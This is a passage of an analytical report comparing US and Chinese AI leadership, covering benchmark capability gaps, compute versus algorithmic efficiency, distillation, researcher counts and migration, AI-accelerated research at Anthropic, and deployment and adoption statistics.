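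The percentage means very little, because Arena's ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, 2.7% would become 1.6% with no change in the votes. The 39-point gap is more informative, because it implies that voters should prefer the leader 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, of the time. Epoch AI reports that voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, its smaller and cheaper version, at the same 56% rate. Those two models are four points apart on the Epoch index, or three and a half months of progress at the average pace. Voters often can't tell which of two good answers is better, so two models can be close in votes and still differ greatly on hard tasks.

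Percentage gaps on ordinary benchmarks have a different flaw, because they shrink as both sides approach the maximum score. Suppose the leader scores 80% and the follower 60%, a shortfall of a quarter. Later they score 96% and 90%, a shortfall of about 6%. The leader's odds of solving a task were 2.7 times the follower's in both cases, so by the formula above the difference in ability has not changed. Reported falls in the gap between US and Chinese models may therefore overstate how much China has caught up, and the percentages can't be converted into months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 10 to 15% over the previous year (The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*), and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to around 3% by October.

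### Kimi K3 and the direction of the gap

Some analysts concluded from Kimi K3 that China had closed the gap with the US. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates of a six-to-12-month gap. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that China had caught up at the frontier. The evidence for this view includes Kimi K3's first place in Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a website that users see, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 puts it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

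Kimi K3 did much worse in other domains. It solved about 39% of the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, against almost 90% for some American models, according to The Decoder. A joint assessment by the British and American government testers, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found it significantly below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity. The Artificial Analysis index leaves out much of this gap because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, 24 also tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or biology. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the overall gap to be at least four months and probably six, which agrees with Epoch AI's index.

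A government that worries about cyberattacks should base its safety plan on the gap in cyber capability, not on the average gap across domains. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as of October 2026.

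Whether the gap is growing depends partly on whether it is measured in months or points. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would equal nearly seven months. The lag was shorter because the frontier was moving unusually fast, rising from 153.1 in November 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, or about 20 points a year. A follower can therefore be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability.

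The choice of benchmarks can also distort a trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark belongs to a particular era of models, so applying one fixed set to every year is a mistake. A test that separated models well in 2024 may not separate the models available two years later.

The latest reports point to a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on 27 November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. This forecast is plausible, given that American companies released stronger models in the autumn. A planner in December 2026 could reasonably assume a gap of five to seven months and check that the plan still works at four and nine.

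### Unreleased models and the forward gap

All of these estimates compare models that companies have released or at least announced. If the leader keeps its models to itself for longer than the follower does, the real gap is larger:

real gap = measured gap + leader's delay before release − follower's delay

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how long the delay between internal use and public release can be. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, and selected organisations got it on 7 April. The first public model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June, three and a half months after staff got Mythos. If Chinese developers typically release a model one month after finishing it, a measured gap of five months would become seven and a half. Chinese delays are not public, so this correction is a guess, but it probably lengthens the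 gap because American companies do more safety testing before release, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to their delay.

The measured gap is also backward-looking, like the lags in the first two sections. To know how long its current best model will stay out of a rival's reach, a government has to forecast the forward gap. The backward gap for Kimi K3 was about five months. But scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and expected no Chinese model to match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. The trends for Moonshot and Zhipu alone gave late December 2026, almost nine months after the launch. These forecasts assume that Chinese developers keep improving at the same pace, including whatever they gain by copying American releases.

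### Separating know-how from compute

With a gap in hand, the inference takes one division:

efficiency ratio = effective-compute ratio / compute ratio

Converting the gap into an effective-compute ratio, as in the first section, requires a yearly growth factor for effective compute. The factor for compute alone is again about 2.5. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach a given level of capability with a sixth of the compute it needed a year earlier. Together, these make effective compute grow by 2.5 × 6, or about 15-fold a year.

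At 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, a seven-month gap corresponds to a ratio of 15^(7/12), or about 4.9. If the leader used 3.5 times as much compute as the follower, it got 4.9 / 3.5 = 1.4 times as much from each unit of compute. At sixfold annual growth in that efficiency, the advantage is worth ln 1.4 / ln 6 = 0.19 years. The leader is therefore a little over two months ahead in know-how, and most of the seven-month gap comes from having more compute.

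Small changes in the inputs can reverse this result. In the table, a ratio below one means the follower appears more efficient.

| Capability gap | Effective-compute ratio | Efficiency ratio if the leader used 3.5 times the compute | Efficiency ratio if it used 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 5 months | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 7 months | 4.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 9 months | 7.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

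If one country has 3.5 times as much compute as the other, a gap of 5.6 months implies that the two are equally efficient. The plausible range for the gap in 2026 includes 5.6 months, so these numbers are not enough to say with confidence which country has the better algorithms.

The growth factor is just as uncertain. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The figures above are consistent with this, since a sixfold gain in efficiency accounts for about two thirds of 15-fold growth (ln 6 / ln 15). Kaplan may have meant an even larger share. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of their training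 compute have usually been too high. If the compute used to train frontier models had not grown at all, effective compute would have grown only sixfold a year. A seven-month gap would then equal a 2.8-fold difference in effective compute, and even if the leader had a 3.5-fold advantage in compute, the follower would appear slightly more efficient.

Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with the dominance of algorithms, because the experiments that produce better algorithms run on chips. A country that lost its lead in chips would keep its existing know-how but gain new know-how more slowly.

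### Why a tenfold edge makes the follower look better

If American developers have ten times as much compute as Chinese developers, which is near the middle of the estimates, a seven-month gap implies that the Chinese developers are twice as efficient. That would put them almost five months ahead in know-how. Some Chinese work is very efficient, but there are good reasons not to believe this result.

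Most importantly, the tenfold ratio covers all the chips in use, but the division needs only the compute used to train the two models whose scores produced the gap. If the American developer has ten times as many chips but spends 7% of its compute on its flagship model, while the Chinese developer spends 20%, the edge in training compute is 10 × 7 / 20, or 3.5. Kaplan's remark suggests that the real edge may be well below ten. A model trained with 10^26 operations used less than seven times as much compute as Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-Max, according to Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Qwen3-Max.

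Copying also distorts the result, because it raises the follower's score without improving its own methods. Suppose training on American models' outputs saved a Chinese developer two thirds of the compute it would otherwise have needed. Without that help, the effective-compute ratio would have been 14.6 instead of 4.9, and the leader would be 1.5 times as efficient even if it had ten times the compute.

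DeepSeek-R1 may be the best-known case in which both problems arise. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10^24 operations, and guesses 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. With the gap of 1.1 to 4.3 months from the first table, the division implies that DeepSeek was four to eight times as efficient as OpenAI. But the figure for o1 is very rough. DeepSeek also already knew that a model could learn to reason step by step, which OpenAI had to discover.

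Efficiency may also depend on scale. Epoch AI argues that some inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, and gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a small run but cuts it to a fifth for a run a hundred times larger. Two developers who know the method equally well but train at these different scales will get different efficiency from it, and the division will make the one with more chips appear to have better know-how. If many important methods behave this way, compute and know-how are harder to separate than the formula implies, and a developer that loses compute would also lose some of its efficiency.

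Finally, developers within one country can differ widely in efficiency. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took about 7.6 times as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Both estimates are speculative, but the difference between these two American companies is larger than any plausible difference between the United States and China. An efficiency ratio between two models therefore describes their countries only if the best developer's methods reach the other developers in each country.

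### Three ways to make up for missing compute

Where the follower's know-how comes from also matters for planning. Epoch AI distinguishes three routes for a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute: inventing better methods, replicating the rivals' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Each route narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps its rivals. If both sides adopt the same method and gain equally, a tenfold difference in compute stays tenfold.

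A shortage of compute can encourage invention. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory that a model needs while it reads a long text, and a form of trial-and-error training that needs less compute. A company with small training runs can also more easily risk trying an unproven method, because failure on a very large run is extremely expensive. But testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, so companies with more compute can test more methods. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google produced modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with scale, and the first reasoning models. It therefore expects compute-poor developers to invent more slowly than their rivals, if anything.

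Replicating a method is faster than developing it. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it almost doubles in that time. Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu also still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could simply copy what works. Leaders can adopt followers' methods too, particularly when the followers publish their work.

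Distillation, which means training on a rival's outputs, probably helps the most. It takes little data, since about four billion tokens (word fragments) of DeepSeek-R1's output can pass its abilities to another model. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI has patchy evidence on how much distillation reduces the compute needed. In one test, the reduction was a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics benchmark but only several-fold on a science benchmark. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold.

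A smaller model can absorb only so much ability from a larger one. DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Models distilled from it score 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in real use, and they still need their own trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task. The leader can also keep its best model private, so the follower can learn only from older ones.

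A follower can get ahead in know-how only by inventing new methods. Replication can at best bring its methods level with the leader's, and distillation brings its model close to one that already exists. Both can still help it overtake the leader indirectly, because a developer that uses fewer resources to catch up has more left for its own ideas. If it later obtained as many chips as its rival, equal know-how would be enough to match it.

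The size of the gap roughly indicates whether a follower relies on copying or independent work. A developer that only copied would have to wait for the leader's release, collect outputs or work out the method, and then train its own model. If training takes three months, its gap on a broad index would rarely fall below about four months. That is also the smallest gap in Epoch AI's figures for China since 2023, and Kimi K3 was only slightly further behind. Heavy reliance on copying would explain gaps of this size, but independent work with fewer chips could cause the same delay. A Chinese model that came within two months of the frontier on hard mathematics and private tests would be much better evidence of independent work, and copying could hardly explain one that took the lead.

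## Measuring the lead in researchers

Analysts disagree about which country leads in AI researchers. The BCG Henderson Institute (2026), a consultancy's think tank, credits America's overall AI lead partly to its strength in talent. *The Weakest Link*, by the American advocacy group ARI, lists talent among the areas where China may have the advantage. The answer depends on whom analysts count as researchers, how they assign each person to a country, and whether they count the researchers a country has or those it is gaining.

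### Whom to count, and for which country

China leads on the broadest counts, though most of the people counted don't work on AI. ARI expected China to produce 77,000 STEM PhDs in 2025 and the United States roughly 40,000. It also counted seven million software engineers in China in 2023 and four million in the United States.

Authors at top research conferences are a much narrower group. The think tank MacroPolo tracked authors at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. According to Ostrovsky, its data show that China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, but many of them work in America. The United States therefore leads when researchers are counted by where they work rather than where they come from. That lead was already shrinking, since the share of these researchers working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022.

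| Group | Assigned to a country by | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| New science and engineering PhDs, 2025 | place of training | China, 1.9 to 1 |
| Software engineers, 2023 | place of work | China, 1.75 to 1 |
| Top AI researchers (NeurIPS authors) | origin | China, by a wide margin |
| Top AI researchers (NeurIPS authors), 2022 | place of work | United States |

The few hundred people who run frontier training matter most for the next model, but no public count of them exists. The nearest substitute is the author list of a model's technical papers. OpenAI's document on the abilities and risks of its o1 model has 265 authors. DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 between them, of whom only 31 appear on all seven. This doesn't show that DeepSeek has the larger team, because its list covers several models and companies have different rules about whom to credit. ARI wants the US government to track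 talent within the major labs every month, which would be a better basis for comparison.

The best measure for a plan that depends on the next frontier model is the number of experienced frontier staff, grouped by current employer. Counting researchers by where they trained is more useful for a ten-year forecast, because it shows whether a country could replace the people it lost. Broad counts of engineers are mostly relevant to deployment.

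### The 89% fall in researchers moving to America

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. The data come from the company Zeki, which identifies AI talent from visible work such as papers, datasets and new models.

The report measures mobility by net flow (arrivals minus departures), as a 12-month rolling average. American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. If the 89% decline since 2017 refers to this series, net flow was about 236 in 2017. It would then have risen by more than a third before falling by 92%, although "since 2017" suggests a steady decline.

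Net flow can also collapse even if arrivals stay the same. If 300 people arrive and 64 leave, the net flow is 236. If 300 arrive but 274 leave, it drops to 26. The published series doesn't show whether fewer people are coming or more are leaving, although the headline wording implies that fewer are coming.

Even at the lower figure, the United States is still gaining people. If the averages are monthly, a net gain of 26 comes to about 310 people a year, or 0.14% of the 220,520 AI authors and inventors that Zeki finds in the country. Even the 2022 peak rate would have added less than 2% in a year. A government planning a pause for next year can therefore treat its stock of researchers as nearly fixed, unless the few who leave are the ones running frontier training. A lasting fall in migration would matter much more over a decade.

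Zeki's data leave out talent in China, which is the biggest limitation for comparing the two countries. The 89% fall therefore doesn't show that researchers are choosing China over the United States.

American visa policy could further reduce the flow of foreign researchers. Ostrovsky describes a new $100,000 fee on visas for foreign talent, which the business professor Subodha Kumar warned could hurt American innovation. The fee is too recent to have started the decline, which began after 2022. Chinese limits on foreign travel by AI staff would also reduce arrivals, even if American jobs were attractive, so an analyst should check both countries' rules before attributing the decline to either.

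### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Zegart and Johnston, in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*, traced each DeepSeek author's full institutional history instead of recording only the current affiliation. Their 2025 study covered 223 authors of five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 (55%) had trained and worked only at Chinese institutions. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which added two papers and brought the total to 356 authors. The share was almost unchanged at 53.5% (145 of 271).

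The affiliations of the other 85 authors are unknown, so the share with purely Chinese careers could be anywhere from 41% to 65%. Even 41% would mean that China can staff much of a frontier developer with people who never studied or worked at a foreign institution.

Foreign experience seems more common in DeepSeek's core team than among its authors overall. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. DeepSeek may therefore owe more to training abroad than the figure for all its authors suggests.

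A rise in citation counts doesn't by itself show that a lab has hired better researchers, though. The median DeepSeek author's count rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers were citing the company's own 2025 papers.

Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States struggles to keep the researchers it trains. Among DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States went back. This is weak evidence about retention because the sample includes only people who wrote DeepSeek papers. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, 900 stay, and 20 of the 100 who return join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek would find that all 20 had returned to China, although 90% of the original group had stayed in the United States.

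To measure retention, an analyst should list all the leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in a given year and find out where each one works several years later. The analyst should count students separately from established staff, because losing a new graduate is very different from losing a senior researcher at a frontier lab.

### What changes when a researcher moves

A researcher who moves from the leading country to its rival lowers one country's total and raises the other's. If the leader has 60 top researchers and the rival has 30, the lead disappears after 15 moves, half the difference. If the researchers went to a third country instead, it would take 30 departures. Selling chips to the rival, by contrast, need not reduce the number of chips the leader has.

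The move also copies know-how. Former colleagues still know the methods they developed together, so both countries now have them. (For the same reason, insiders are a security risk even if they never steal a file.)

A country's lead can also consist largely of another country's citizens. Suppose the leader employs 60 researchers and its rival employs 30, but 25 of the leader's researchers are citizens of the rival. Counted by citizenship, the leader is behind 35 to 55. The employer count is the right measure of who is doing the work today. The citizenship count gives a rough idea of how many researchers the leader could lose if visa rules, pay or relations between the two countries changed.

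Both countries pay heavily to attract these people. ARI describes Chinese recruitment packages with signing bonuses above $400,000, housing and other benefits. American companies have reportedly offered a few exceptional researchers bonuses of up to $100 million. Money is unlikely to decide every case, since family ties and access to computing power also matter.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

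If Parrack is right that more compute will mean more AI systems doing research, all these headcounts will matter less. The best evidence on how far this has gone comes from a single company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

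Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

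Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the work of each researcher. By the previous section's figures, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which is 2.5-fold from chips multiplied by sixfold from algorithms. Doubling that pace means growing 225-fold (15²) a year. If chips still contribute 2.5-fold, algorithms must contribute 90-fold, so algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 times as fast as before (ln 90 / ln 6).

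Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar figure and then asks how much extra labour it would take. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making progress 2.5 times as fast requires 2.5², or about 6.3, times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12 times. Cotra compares the tenfold speedup to giving each person ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that hiring any number of people would have achieved as much.

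Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. With these exponents, making progress 2.5 times as fast requires 5.3 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only 2.5 times as much if research compute grows by the same factor. On this account, AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because the compute used for experiments could have grown faster even if training compute did not.

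For a comparison between countries, this disagreement matters less than it might seem, because either explanation favours the country with more compute.

It matters more whether AI multiplies the work of human researchers or replaces them. If AI makes researchers in both countries five times as fast, a 2 to 1 lead in people stays 2 to 1. But suppose AI agents can do the whole job. One country has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run agents that do the work of 9,000 more, while its rival has 2,000 researchers and enough chips for the equivalent of 1,000 more. The first country has half as many human researchers as its rival, but more than three times the research workforce when agents are counted.

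Anthropic seems closer to the first case. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to. Anthropic already employed many experienced researchers, so its acceleration doesn't show that a country without such people could make the same progress if it had the chips.

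### How good AI's research judgement is

Researchers call the ability to choose good problems, design useful experiments and interpret the results "research taste". If AI had it, a country could much more easily make up for a shortage of senior researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experiment design and interpretation on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip.

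Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, and the experts cost $9,123. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration.

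TasteVal did not test how well participants choose problems, which is perhaps the scarcest part of research judgement. It also gave them a quick and reliable score, which frontier research rarely provides. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. The experts had not attempted this harder version, so 0.54 probably underestimates how the model would compare with them on equal terms.

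Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions and found no inventions by the models. Most submissions combined or tuned existing methods. The human submissions contained no inventions either, so the result may reflect the short tasks as much as any weakness in the models. Humans and models differed more clearly in how they judged evidence. The strongest human participants measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

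AI does less well on tests of broader judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. The researchers could share a mistaken preference, so agreeing with them doesn't make a model right, but the models had not learned to reproduce expert judgement.

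*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the work that human research communities went on to publish. The AI proposals often identified the same problems but much less often proposed the same concrete approaches. This doesn't prove that the AI ideas were worse, since an unmatched approach might still be good. Generating more proposals helped, but even with populations up to 17 times larger, the results plateaued well below the human level. A country with plenty of chips may therefore still gain something from hiring more researchers that it can't get by running more copies of the same model.

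## Measuring the lead in deployment

"Deployment" can mean how many people and firms use AI, how deeply they use it in their work, how much AI work a country's chips run, or whose models the rest of the world uses. The United States probably runs the most AI work, and China leads in downloads of open models. Adoption figures are too inconsistent to show a clear leader.

### How many people use AI

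Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) uses the same method for the United States and China. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. The estimates are based on anonymised data from Microsoft's own software, adjusted for device market share and internet access. In the first quarter of 2026, the share was 31.3% in the United States and 16.4% in China. ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that the American share rose to 33.0% in the second quarter.

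China's official figure is much higher. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that more than half the population used generative AI by the end of June. China has roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64, so Microsoft's share implies about 160 million users, less than a quarter of the official figure.

Microsoft's figure for China is probably too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that the data cover parts of China poorly and leave out AI features built into other software. Microsoft also found growth of only 0.1 percentage points in China in early 2026, while Wang's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026) reports that use of AI assistants and office tools more than doubled in a year. But the official figure is also an estimate, and a count of users doesn't distinguish someone who asks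 a chatbot one question a month from someone who uses it all day.

An American survey is a better match for the official Chinese number. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) cites a survey in which 50% of adults used generative AI outside work in November 2025, and 41% of workers used it at work. If the 50% figure is comparable to the Chinese one, the United States reached 50% at most seven months before China. The lag looks much longer in Microsoft's data, where the American share was already 26.3% in the first half of 2025, well above China's share in 2026.

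The survey comparison seems more reliable, so a planner could treat the two countries as roughly equal in the share of people using AI. China has far more users in total. Even by Microsoft's low estimate, it has more than twice as many as the United States, which has about 70 million by the same method.

### How many firms use it, and how deeply

Estimates for firms vary even more, because they cover different firms and different kinds of use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes a survey that asks a representative sample of American businesses about AI every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) give more recent survey results. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares the survey with payment records and a McKinsey poll. Yotzov,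 Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives for *Firm Data on AI* (2026).

| Firms measured | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All US businesses, autumn 2026 (Kent Applied) | Use in any business function | 24.6% |
| US businesses with 250 or more staff, autumn 2026 (Willison) | Use in any business function | 40.7% |
| US businesses in the payment data of the company Ramp, September 2026 (Benaich) | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
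| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (Yotzov and colleagues) | Active use, as executives report it | 69% |
| Organisations in 97 countries, mid-2026 (Benaich) | Regular use in at least one function | nearly 90% |

The best recent Chinese figure comes from People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026), which reports that more than 30% of manufacturers with a yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) used AI by June 2026. This is higher than the 24.6% for all American businesses, but it doesn't show that China leads, because the American figure includes many tiny firms, which use AI less. Among American firms with at least 20 staff, the rates run from 23.8% for the smallest to 40.7% for the largest, and the Chinese figure falls within that range. This comparison is still rough, because the American rates cover all industries, not just manufacturing.

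These numbers cast doubt on two claims about China's lead. SAN's figure of 67% for Chinese manufacturing is more than twice the official one. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, says that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than China's. That might be true, but the available surveys don't establish it.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and started asking whether they used it in any business function. The reported American adoption rate jumped as a result, so joining the two series overstates the growth in AI use.

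A firm can also count as an adopter while hardly using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers, though not all of those workers necessarily used it. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives are probably not the heaviest users, and the survey included no Chinese firms. People's Daily says AI is now used throughout Chinese manufacturing, from design to maintenance, but gives no figures for hours of use or gains in output.

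### How much AI work each country runs

The natural unit for AI work is the token. No statistical agency counts tokens for both countries, so analysts have to estimate the amount of work from computing capacity.

According to Wang, the official figure for China's AI computing capacity in June 2026 was 2,185 exaflops (2,185 × 10^18 operations per second), up 177% in a year. Chinese statistics usually count 16-bit operations. If this figure does too, the total equals about 2.2 million H100s, which fits the compute section's estimate of 1.9 million for the end of 2025. The United States had several times as much.

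But capacity can overstate how much work data centres do. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) notes that data centres in some Chinese regions with subsidised electricity were only 20 to 30% utilised. At 25% utilisation, a thousand chips do as much work as 250 fully utilised chips.

### Whose models the world uses

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. According to Luong, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in August 2025. Late that year, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese, and developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen family. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that Chinese models held the top six places on one global usage ranking.

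Price helps explain this. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index.

However, downloads are a poor measure of total use. One download can serve a million people or sit unused on a laptop, and the leading American models never appear in the count because their developers don't release the weights. A ranking based on developers who buy many models through one reseller would also miss people who use ChatGPT directly. China leads in open models, but Chan (2026) points out in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that American companies earn far more from their models.

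### Why diffusion might matter more than invention

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives the main historical argument for taking deployment seriously. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, can improve nearly every industry, so most of the gains come from spreading them widely, which takes decades. In his account, the country that benefits most is the one with enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to each trade, even if another country has the best inventors. Many scholars have instead held that countries rise by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits.

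Ding's cases include the decades before the First World War. Germany had outstanding scientists and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from American gun factories to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and professional societies set common standards for parts, so factories could easily adopt each other's methods.

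One objection is that the United States had many other advantages, including about one and a half times Germany's population, a huge domestic market and abundant coal, oil and iron. Ding studies only three industrial revolutions, too few to separate the effect of diffusion from the effects of these advantages. Ding's argument is still a good reason to measure deployment separately, but it concerns economic power over decades and doesn't show that a lead in adoption would help with a safety plan lasting a year.

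Nor does the theory automatically favour China. Ding's own assessment, as the first section noted, was that China is weak at adoption.

### The case that China is running different races

Kyle Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, thinks the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute and reaching human-level general AI. But Chan thinks China's policymakers mostly want AI to improve the rest of the economy, so the country is competing in efficiency, adoption and physical industry.

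Chinese developers make their models efficient partly because they have too few chips. They design models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, and they store each parameter in fewer bits. A model that needs half the compute per answer can serve twice as many people on the same chips. American developers use these methods too, but Chan considers them more central to Chinese research.

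In physical industry, China has a dense network of suppliers for batteries, sensors and motors. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, though that figure doesn't show how many do useful work. Chinese carmakers are experimenting with humanoids on assembly lines. Chan also says that Tesla and Google's Waymo lead in self-driving cars and that American companies have some of the best models for controlling robots, but expects these companies to struggle to match Chinese manufacturing volumes.

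Luong explains how open models and manufacturing could reinforce each other through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, a company releases a model, others adapt it, and their improvements attract more users and developers. For instance, ByteDance built a small video-captioning model on one of Alibaba's, and it became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. In the physical loop, factories use cheap models and collect data from their machines, developers use the data to improve the models, and the better models take on more factory work.

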